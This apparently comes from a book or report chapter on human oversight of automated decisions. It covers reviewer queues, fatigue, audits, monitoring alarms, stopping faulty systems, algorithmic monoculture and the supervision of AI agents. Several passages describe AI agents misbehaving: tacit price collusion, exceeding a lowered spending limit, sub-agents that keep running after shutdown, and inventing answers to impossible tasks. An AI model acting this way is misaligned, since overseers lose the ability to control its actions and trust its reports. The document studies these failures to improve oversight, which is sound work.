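A reviewer who averages 12 minutes a case can handle 5 an hour. If 4 cases arrive each hour, the mean wait is 4 ÷ (5 × 1) = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. If 4.75 arrive, the mean wait is 4.75 ÷ (5 × 0.25) = 3.8 hours. A 19 per cent increase in cases therefore makes the wait almost five times as long. If 5 arrive each hour, the backlog grows without limit.

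Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, gives the version for *c* reviewers who share one queue:

mean wait = *P* / (*c*μ − λ)

Here *P* is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. With one reviewer, *P* is λ/μ and the two formulas agree. For five reviewers with 20 arrivals an hour, *P* is 55 per cent and the mean wait is about 7 minutes. With 23.75 arrivals an hour, *P* is 88 per cent and the mean wait is 42 minutes. Sharing a queue helps because no case waits behind a slow one while another reviewer sits idle, but the wait still climbs steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

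Besanson points out that review comes too late if it happens after the action can no longer be undone. In one example, an AI agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system cancels it if none responds. Cancelling is a sensible default for a purchase, but a claimant in the benefits office needs money while a decision is on hold, so a provisional payment might be safer there.

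Quick reviews can also lengthen the queue by creating later work. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that people do themselves, which take an hour on average, with tasks that AI drafts and people check, which average 51 minutes. Most of the AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but in 15 per cent of cases the check misses an error that takes much longer to fix. These occasional long jobs delay every task behind them. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for the manual work and 42 for the AI-assisted work. The AI-assisted queue is shorter only when the team is busy enough for the saving in average time to outweigh the variation in task times.

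If a hurried reviewer misses a wrongful refusal, it may return to the benefits office as an appeal. If the same five people handle appeals, they may spend hours on the case after saving a few minutes on the first review.

### Who gets a reviewer when the office is busy

An office can shorten the review queue by sending fewer cases to people. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system that scores each case for risk, decides those below a threshold itself and escalates the rest to people. They prove three results about the threshold that minimises the combined cost of errors, staff time and delay.

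The best threshold stays the same or rises as the backlog grows. An extra review takes little more than the reviewer's time when nobody is waiting, but with fifty cases waiting it delays all fifty, so a case must be riskier to justify it.

When the algorithm becomes less reliable, perhaps because a change in the benefit rules has made its training data out of date, it is less obvious whether the office should escalate more cases. Each automated decision is more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold and escalate more. But the office can also expect more dangerous cases later, which is a reason to save reviewers' time for them. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall or stay the same if the first effect is at least as large as the second. They think this is typical where mistakes do far more harm than delays, but an office would have to check that it holds.

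Wang and Rachev's last result is a limit on what any threshold can achieve. Suppose the office's safety standard requires people to review 3,500 claims a month and the team can review 3,000. Either the system decides some claims that the standard reserves for people, or the backlog grows by 500 a month. They conclude that the office must hire more staff or accept fewer cases. A more accurate algorithm would also help by reducing the number of claims that need human review.

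All three proofs assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, so they probably overstate the value of escalation. Wang and Rachev also report a simulation in which a flexible threshold cut total costs by 55 per cent compared with a fixed one. That figure deserves less weight because they put the combined capacity of five reviewers at 7.5 cases a minute, when at 1.2 cases each it should be 6.

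A threshold that moves with the backlog also treats like cases differently. Of two claimants with identical files and scores, only the one who applied on a quiet day might get a reviewer. That would be hard to justify to the other claimant, even though it may be the most efficient use of the reviewers' time.

Reviewers ration their own attention in a similar way. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds:

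θ / (κ*K*)

Here θ is the cost of the delay that another unit of review time causes, κ is how quickly she finds errors, and *K* is the cost of missing one. A longer queue raises θ, so she checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold for checking a draft from an 11 per cent chance of error to 33 per cent, so she reviews less carefully even though there are more errors to find.

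Bartolucci and Vivo call this response rational, and I agree, provided that *K* includes everyone's losses. If the office counts the cost of handling an appeal but ignores the rent a claimant could not pay, the reviewer will check too little even by the model's standard.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The reviewers discussed so far had limited time but did not tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a person who tires while approving the actions of an AI agent that writes and runs code. Turan chose 125 possible actions, mostly difficult ones, and labelled them by hand, 42 as safe and 83 as needing approval or blocking. A guard program scored each action for risk, let the low-scoring ones run and escalated the rest.

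The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to 20 per cent. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard escalated.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
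| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety follows an inverted U as the guard escalates more actions to the reviewer. It rises at first because fewer dangerous actions run unseen, then falls because the reviewer gets worn out checking harmless actions and later approves dangerous ones.

Turan modelled this fatigue rather than measuring it in people. As Turan acknowledges, the inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so the simulation cannot show that real reviewers do. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, though breaks would presumably restore some of her reliability.

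The figures of 64 and 72 per cent depend on this guard, which was poor at separating safe from dangerous actions, and on a deliberately hard set of cases, so they are not targets for other systems. Even at the safest setting, a reviewer who tired after ten reviews let through more than half of the dangerous actions.

### Fatigue in real jobs

During the Second World War, radar operators began to detect fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of watching, and many laboratory experiments have since found a similar decline. The experimental results may not apply to real work, however, because participants know that no one will be harmed if they miss something.

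In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in clinical practice, using mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England's screening programme. The 360 experts read up to 200 women's mammograms in a session, without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers they detected did not change over the session.

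Other parts of their performance improved. At the start of a session they recalled 4.66 per cent of women for further tests. By the 200th woman this had fallen to 3.24 per cent, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per woman also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became less willing to report cancer in doubtful cases, rather than better at recognising it. In other settings, such a change can reduce correct detections. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that they review, false alarms fell by 19 per cent over the first 100 cases of a session, and correct detections fell by about 5 per cent.

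The English result shows that skilled people can search for rare problems for more than an hour without missing more of them as time passes. But those experts chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. A clerk with a quota can do neither, so we can't conclude that she would stay alert all afternoon.

Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for declining judgement among staff at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of it. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 company earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

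An office would do better to measure fatigue among its own staff than to assume it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less often as they tire, and planting errors to see whether staff still catch them. They also suggest rotating staff between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. If the benefits reviewers caught as many planted errors at four in the afternoon as at ten in the morning, shorter shifts would waste time without helping them catch more.

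### Errors that reviewers seldom see

There is stronger evidence that people miss things because they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. Even then, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers.

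Later, six of the same radiologists looked at all 100 cases in a single session, in which half of the women had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in ordinary work, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them. They knew that the second session was a study, which may explain some of the difference, though people probably try harder when they think a patient's life depends on them.

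This gives an office another reason to choose cases that are likely to contain errors. In the example with 3,000 well-chosen claims, 10 per cent are wrong instead of 5, but the calculation assumed that this did not make reviewers more alert. If it did, they would correct more than 208 errors. The gain might be modest, since Evans and colleagues tested a much larger difference, between 1 and 50 per cent. Some of it might also come from reviewers being more suspicious, which would lead them to override more correct decisions.

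Another way to make errors less rare is to plant them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of the displays. In one condition they added displays with known targets and told students afterwards whether they had been right. The students then found more of the real targets and raised hardly any more false alarms. This suggests that planted errors can help people find real ones without simply making them more suspicious.

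In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. An office that planted only misread payslips might therefore help its reviewers notice misread payslips but not mistaken identities. Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. The students saw 50 for every 250 real cases, and at that rate a team that can review 3,000 claims could review only 2,500 real ones.

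Becker and colleagues also review several remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at. Making people wait before they answered failed too, so taking longer does not guarantee a better search.

### Two reviewers for one case

An office that worries about missed errors may add a second reviewer. If two people each catch 70 per cent of errors and work independently, only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) should escape both. But each may put in less effort because she knows there is another reviewer, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

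Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by asking people to search images for a rare letter. Some worked alone and others as the first or second inspector in a pair. When neither inspector saw the other's findings, both searched as hard as people working alone. Pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, compared with 40 per cent for individuals. Pairs also raised more false alarms, with three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

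In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that appeared to come from a reliable partner, and she spent significantly less time searching, so the office would lose some of the effort it was paying for. Pairs still found more targets than individuals did, and the second inspector raised fewer false alarms than the first.

People may do worse at monitoring a machine when they work in pairs. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than one person. In a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked so few of the automated system's decisions that the two together checked no more than someone working alone.

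A person can also rely too much on a machine that has already done the inspection. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right for three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those checking after the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected almost all of each board, so the students checking after the robot apparently looked at defects without noticing them.

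A log of what a reviewer opened or clicked would not show this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a related problem among 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Even without loafing, a second review takes time from other work if an office's hours are fixed. Cymek's pairs spent about twice as long on each image as individuals did, so the experiment does not show whether two short inspections beat one long one. Under the curve assumed for the benefits office, they do not. Suppose two reviewers each spend six minutes on each of the 3,000 well-chosen claims, instead of one spending twelve. If neither can see the errors that leave no trace in the file, together they catch 69 per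 cent, the same as one would. But if either can override the algorithm, they make almost twice as many false overrides, so review reduces errors by about 100 instead of 150. A second reviewer helps more if she has different skills or evidence, such as from a telephone call to the claimant.

### Hiring more people or choosing better cases

More staff would delay the fall in returns but not prevent it, though a defender of human review can fairly blame part of the fall on fixed staffing or badly chosen cases. In the worked example, ten reviewers can spend 7.2 minutes on every claim, which cuts the number of errors from 510 to about 410. Fifteen reviewers cut it to 356, but five who concentrate on well-chosen claims cut it to 346. Even with unlimited time, the reviewers would miss 100 errors and add 190.

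Naito argues that hiring can also fail to keep up with growing demand. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. At 30 per cent annual growth, doubling capacity at the outset delays that point by about 2.6 years if capacity does not grow further.

Naito has not fitted this mathematical model to any institution. It applies best where anyone can use AI to produce more submissions. Patent applications in Japan, for example, reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. Benefit claims, by contrast, depend mostly on how many people are out of work or in need, so an office could probably hire enough staff to keep up. Software agents that request permission for thousands of actions a day are much closer to the case that worries Naito.

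Choosing the right cases to review helps the benefits office more than tripling its staff, but it requires a way to tell which decisions are likely to be wrong. The algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. On 10,000 claims a month, the difference would be 960 reviews.

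Some standard ways of selecting uncertain cases for review miss the ones that matter most. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) examines conformal prediction, which passes a case to a person when it cannot narrow the possible answers to one. A system can meet a target of including the right answer in 90 per cent of all cases while including it in 96 per cent of common cases and under 1 per cent of rare ones. Many of the rare cases may then never reach a reviewer.

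Setting the target separately for common and rare cases largely solved this problem. Across 15 datasets, including credit, fraud and medical records, it raised the share of rare cases whose set contained the right answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also calculate that escalation is worthwhile when a review costs less than the saving from avoided errors divided by the share of cases that people review.

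The benefits office can make a similar calculation. If it chooses claims at random, its reviewers spend almost 13 hours for each error they remove, after subtracting the errors they add. If it chooses claims well, they spend about four. It is reasonable to spend four hours of staff time to prevent a wrongful refusal that could leave a family without a home, though perhaps not to prevent a small overpayment.

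The defender's objection is therefore mostly right about selection but only partly right about staffing. Good selection still leaves 7,000 claims a month that no reviewer sees, and 200 of these are decided wrongly. Refusals among the 7,000 would generally be solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the office instead looked briefly at every claim, it could appear to avoid the article's restrictions while making more mistakes.

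## Supervising many automated decisions without approving each one

A supervisor on the loop watches the system's results and steps in when something changes, which can protect some of the claimants whose files no reviewer opens. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend this role when people cannot decide fast enough and do not need to approve every decision. They consider advance approval better suited to separate decisions made at long intervals, such as planning a flight path.

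The supervisor has to choose what to measure, decide how large a change should raise an alarm, and check a sample of cases. When she finds a fault, she has to investigate it, stop the system or return it to an earlier version, and correct the decisions the fault affected.

### What to measure and when to raise the alarm

The refusal rate is useful because the office knows it at the end of each day, whereas appeals may take weeks to arrive. Suppose the office decides 500 claims a day and normally refuses 20 per cent of them. The number of refusals will vary around 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9. A faulty software update then causes the model to refuse 15 more people a day, all of whom qualify.

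| Refusals that trigger the alarm | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Average time to notice the fault | Extra wrong refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 or more in a day | One every seven weeks | 2 to 3 working days | About 40 |
| 127 or more in a day | One every two years | 9 working days | About 135 |

The lower threshold spares about 95 people a wrong refusal but leads to roughly seven wasted investigations a year. That is worthwhile for one measure, but a supervisor watching 20 separate measures would face a false alarm about every other working day, and she might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

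The designers of a collision-avoidance system for F-16 fighters had a similar problem. The system takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots' lives. Pilots tend to switch off systems that interfere needlessly, so this one acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. Its designers could calculate the last safe moment to intervene, but that moment is much harder to calculate for a claimant who is waiting for rent money.

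The supervisor still needs several measures, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied nearly 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. The company pymetrics had scored the applicants on how they played online games. Its models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look for discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8, so the system seemed acceptable as a whole. But US guidelines apply this test to each job, and about a tenth of the positions failed it for Black applicants. Roughly a quarter of the applications from Black applicants were for those positions.

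### How many cases to audit

No alarm on the refusal rate will detect a model that refuses the right number of people but the wrong ones. To find that fault, somebody has to open files. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a random audit must cover at least 299 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. At 12 minutes a case, that takes about 60 hours, a tenth of the time that the office's five reviewers have in a month.

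The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she meets. If she catches only 40 per cent of them, she needs 748 cases for the same chance of finding one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, suggests a way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. An organisation can take past cases, establish the right answers with ample time and resources, and then see which errors reviewers catch under their normal workload.

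A random sample also tends to miss faults that affect few people. If 2 per cent of claimants have irregular incomes, an audit of 299 claims will include about six of them. The office should sample such groups separately if it has reason to think the model handles them badly. The same applies to local branches, since a national audit of 299 claims would include an average of about 15 from each of twenty branches, too few to assess any one of them.

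### Stopping the system and repairing its decisions

When an audit finds an error, the supervisor needs to know whether it is a one-off. If the model misread a payslip, for example, she would search for other claims with payslips in the same format and check whether the mistakes began with a software update. Old systems can make this very difficult. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, examined the software that decides Dutch child benefits and income tax. Programmers had added to it for so many years that even IT experts could hardly isolate the rules it applied.

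If a faulty system keeps running while people investigate, wrong decisions accumulate. Suppose a system makes 500 decisions an hour and a fault makes 10 per cent of them wrong. If stopping it takes six hours, it makes 500 × 0.1 × 6 = 300 wrong decisions.

Much of that delay may be organisational. Staff might need two hours to confirm the fault, three to find a manager who is allowed to stop the system, and one to switch it off. Giving somebody on duty that authority in advance would save three hours and prevent 150 bad decisions. Halving the error rate would prevent as many but be much harder.

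Stopping the whole system would also stop the 450 correct decisions it makes each hour. The supervisor might instead hold back refusals while payments continue, or return to the last version that worked. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a process, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect, or require staff to take over by hand. They warn that without such powers, people can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene.

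Switching the system off does not help the people it has already wronged, about 300 out of 3,000, and the office does not know which decisions were wrong. Checking all 3,000 at 12 minutes each would take 600 hours, the whole team's working month. Good records of what caused the fault can considerably shorten the list of decisions to check. The office should also contact the people on that list, since many will not know that anything went wrong.

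A wrong decision is harder to correct once other agencies have used it. In the Netherlands, a computer decides about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year. Each decision also sets a person's official income, which other agencies use to work out means-tested benefits. Zouridis and colleagues found that when an agency withdrew a decision, it sometimes could not delete the data and could only attach a note that the data were wrong. The note protects the citizen only if the next agency's computer takes it into account.

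### Which harms can wait for a monitor

Monitoring suits only decisions whose harm people can reverse. A monitor can notice a pattern only after some mistakes have happened, so the people who suffer those mistakes depend on later repair. An office can repay a withheld benefit with interest, but it cannot undo a deportation after the deported person has been killed, or make strangers forget a medical record it sent them.

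Whether a harm is reversible also depends on how quickly the office works. If the office takes nine days to notice a fault, a day to stop it and a month to reopen the affected claims, it will be too late to reverse any harm that becomes permanent within about six weeks. If a wrongful refusal led to eviction after four weeks, for example, the office would be too late to prevent it, even though it could easily restore the payment.

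An office can delay the effects of some automated decisions so that people have time to catch errors without approving each decision. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, during which people can still cancel a transaction that software has agreed. A benefits office could similarly wait before it ends an existing payment. The delay costs money when the decision was right, and it does not help a new claimant, who has no payment to continue.

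### From the front desk to the software

A supervisor also has to know whose choices she is supervising, and in a decentralised system this may not be obvious. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how Dutch officials lost most of their discretion over student grants. At first, officials often knew the students and could treat each case as they saw fit. They might give a woman less than a man on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

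By the early 1980s, a computer proposed the decision on each student's application, and in practice officials pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided by itself, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Traffic enforcement changed in a similar way. Police officers could once let speeding drivers off with a warning, but from 1990 cameras and computers increasingly issued fixed fines regardless of the circumstances.

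Bovens and Zouridis see gains in automating decisions, since a computer will not be influenced by seeing who owns a car. But the people who turned the law into software still had discretion, because they had to define its vague terms and decide how different rules fitted together. An administrative court rejected the way they had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses. A misreading of that kind affects every student to whom the rule applies.

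Designers seem to have gained further freedom since then. Zouridis and colleagues describe the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, where a small group of developers works in a separate building and regularly proposes changes to the system. Managers must approve the changes, but the developers have considerable influence over which ones managers consider. Front-line officials also keep some hidden discretion, because they can still affect the result through the information they enter, as counsellors did in Poland.

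A private vendor can acquire the same kind of influence. Pymetrics designed the games, trained each model to distinguish an employer's current staff from other people who had played them, and recommended the pass mark. The employer influenced each model mainly by choosing at least 50 of those staff as examples.

Front-line staff can regain some of this power if they are allowed to override the system. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of decision-maker. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister, chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, while a practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker, makes the final decision about each person. If caseworkers could override the algorithm without limit, they could completely undo the minister's policy.

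Even rare overrides can make it hard to tell from the decisions which policy the minister set. Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated this problem with a well-known set of housing data, using the weight that an algorithm gave to two kinds of fairness to represent the minister's values. If a caseworker could change just 1 per cent of decisions, a wide range of weights could have produced the same results. In another simulation, caseworkers each served part of the population and corrected some decisions to match known outcomes. These corrections raised accuracy from 45 to 55 per cent but moved the overall result further from one of the minister's fairness goals.

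Since there were only two possible answers, 55 per cent is barely better than chance. The simulation illustrates how good local corrections can add up to a result nobody chose, but it does not measure how often this happens in real offices. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest regularly giving caseworkers figures on decisions across the whole system, so that they can see the combined effect of their overrides.

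### Why the same person can fail everywhere

Some harms remain invisible even if every office supervises its own decisions well. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of people who could repay a loan, and each has a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of those errors. Each lender's error rate then falls to 3 per cent.

If their models make unrelated mistakes, all three lenders will wrongly refuse about one sound applicant in 37,000 (0.03³). But if they use the same model and data, the model will be wrong about the same people each time. Even with reviewers who work independently, all three will then refuse about one sound applicant in 93 (0.05 × 0.6³). Each lender would measure a 3 per cent error rate in its audit in both situations, so none could tell them apart from its own records.

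Bommasani and colleagues found a related pattern in hiring. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If ten models rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected every time. This comparison is rough because positions differ and some people may suit few of them, but the researchers' own analysis also found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

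Most of these positions had their own model, although 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. But the models used the same 12 core games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. An applicant who had one bad session could therefore have it count against her in every application she made for almost a year. In a simulation, every applicant would have received at least one recommendation by applying for every position, so she was not necessarily unsuitable for all the work on offer.

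In earlier tests on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems which shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so a supervisor who only compares men with women, or one ethnic group with another, may miss it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that an algorithm can be more accurate than the alternatives for any one organisation that uses it and still make decisions worse overall when all organisations adopt it. One explanation is that an applicant gets several separate assessments when organisations use different methods, but only the same assessment repeated when they share one.

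Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of exclusion is exaggerated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, but it does not obviously pick a worse or more biased group. They add that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine.

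This objection is strong for jobs, whose number is more or less fixed, but Hedden and Raghavan concede that it fails when everyone above a set pass mark succeeds. In that case, a shared algorithm does leave more people with nothing. Benefits work this way because an office should pay everyone who qualifies, and loans often work in nearly the same way. A mistaken refusal there does not free a place for another applicant, so people who face the same mistake at every office have a good reason to complain.

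### Who may override rules without an owner

A supervisor may find a fault in a system that no one has the authority to correct. This happened in 2016 on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a currency called ether and runs programs that no single company controls. Investors had put ether worth about $150 million into one of these programs, an investment fund called The DAO.

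In June somebody exploited a flaw in the code and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, out of the main fund. The program's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave people much more time to argue about what to do.

Some users thought the code was the contract, so whatever it allowed had to stand. Others replied that investors had not agreed to the fund's programming errors when they joined it. Developers wrote a version of Ethereum's software that would return the money, but they could not force anyone to run it. An informal vote supported them, although the holders of only a small share of all ether took part. In July most of the network adopted the new version. A minority kept the old record, in which the theft still stood, on a separate network that became known as Ethereum Classic.

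Ethereum therefore had no central authority, but its developers, the operators of its computers and large investors could together override its rules. No rule specified who had to agree or what kind of loss justified an override. The split gave those who disagreed an alternative, which partly provides the consent that Stone and Mittelstadt consider necessary. Benefit claimants have no such alternative to their welfare system. A public system that spreads its decisions over many bodies needs to settle before an emergency who may override them, and that choice needs democratic authority.

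### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make supervision harder because they take many small steps, often faster than a person can follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has disclosed unpublished work.

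Baum and colleagues propose that the person supervising an agent set out her rules, values and priorities beforehand, along with the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. She then inspects its records and revises her instructions. They stress broad aims because an agent can handle each step well and still fail at the task as a whole. For example, a driverless car may brake correctly for every pedestrian but still not follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

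This is a more realistic job than approving every message, but she may forget to specify something important, the software may translate her wishes badly, the agent may not comply, or her inspection may miss the problem. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that she may have only an illusion of control. Their approach therefore still depends on alarms, audits and a way to stop the agent.

Using agents may also make people worse at supervising them. Mitchell and colleagues apply the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success. A tired supervisor who approves any confident summary would then help train the agent to produce more such summaries.

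Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and some of their evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. The precautions they suggest would be sensible even if the effect proved small. Supervisors should regularly do the underlying work without AI, and they should not gain personally from approving its output. Supervisors can also compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw logs, or give it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to check whether it reports the failure or invents an answer.

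An organisation can also monitor the supervisors, for example by checking whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Supervisors who know that their manager counts their questions may also ask more without examining the decisions any more closely.

Further problems arise when agents work for different organisations. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer equipment. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent, a manager cuts the limit to $10,000. The buying agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't simply cancel the deal because another organisation is now relying on it.

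Sometimes no single agent does anything that looks wrong. Reid and colleagues describe sellers whose agents adjust prices in an online marketplace. Each agent learns from experience that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never message each other about prices, and a seller who inspects only its own agent may see only sensible responses to the market. The operator of the marketplace has a better chance of noticing the pattern because it can see all the prices.

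### What a decentralised system needs

A decentralised system needs a named authority, shared records, a working way to stop it and someone who sees the overall pattern of decisions. An organisation can test whether it has these, and the table applies the test to a benefits system in which a ministry sets the rules, a contractor runs the model and local offices send the letters.

| What the system needs | A practical test |
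|---|---|
| A named authority | At nine o'clock on a Friday night, every local office knows who may halt refusals |
| Shared records | An auditor can follow one claim from the ministry's rule to the contractor's score and the office's letter |
| A working stop | In a drill, every part of the system stops within the time allowed, and staff can find all the decisions it made |
| Someone who sees the whole pattern | An analyst can compare refusals across all the offices and find claimants who met the same error more than once |

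The named authority needs power over every organisation involved. If the ministry can stop its own computers but not the contractor's, the contract should give it the right to stop those too. Otherwise, letters may keep going out while the ministry negotiates with the contractor.

Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation may keep a complete log of its own agents' actions and still be unable to connect it with any other organisation's log. They recommend common identities for agents, a log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each participant on its own entries. The signature stops a participant from later disowning an entry, though it does not prove that the entry is true. Even perfect records may not identify a culprit when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm.

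A stop order has to reach everything the system has started. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, and these may keep running after somebody shuts down the first one. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop order down the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case the order doesn't arrive.

Letting someone see the whole pattern of decisions also creates risks. A database that follows people from one office to the next threatens their privacy, and a mistake in it could spread to every office. The analyst can do much of her work with coded identities and doesn't need to see a name until she finds a case that someone should reopen.

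She should also be independent of the vendor. In the hiring study, the employers could not see how the same applicant fared elsewhere, but pymetrics could. Bommasani and colleagues could investigate because pymetrics gave them its data and had no right to veto their findings. Other vendors may be less willing to let researchers look for faults in their products, so a regulator needs the power to demand the records.

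## Approval before use and appeal afterwards

A supervisor discovers a system's faults only after it has decided some cases. A government can act earlier by requiring an office to show that an algorithm works before using it. The government can also let affected people challenge decisions afterwards. Neither safeguard depends on the person who reviews individual cases.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

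Ben Green argues for prior approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.

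Green also thinks these policies do harm. If an algorithm is inaccurate, an agency should improve it or stop using it, but being able to point to a human reviewer reduces the pressure to do either. The reviewer is also convenient to blame. Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible for choosing to use it.

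Green finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling that let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no reason to show a judge a score that must never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

Green accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, and the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did catch many faulty scores. But part of his argument would hold even if reviewers were perfect. A perfect reviewer at the benefits office would correct every departure from the rules but do nothing about an unjust rule, and her good work would make the system harder to oppose.

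### Green's two stages

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it for high-stakes decisions. He thinks some uses, including police facial recognition, should be off limits however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency should consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
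|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People mainly or entirely decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People mainly or entirely decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

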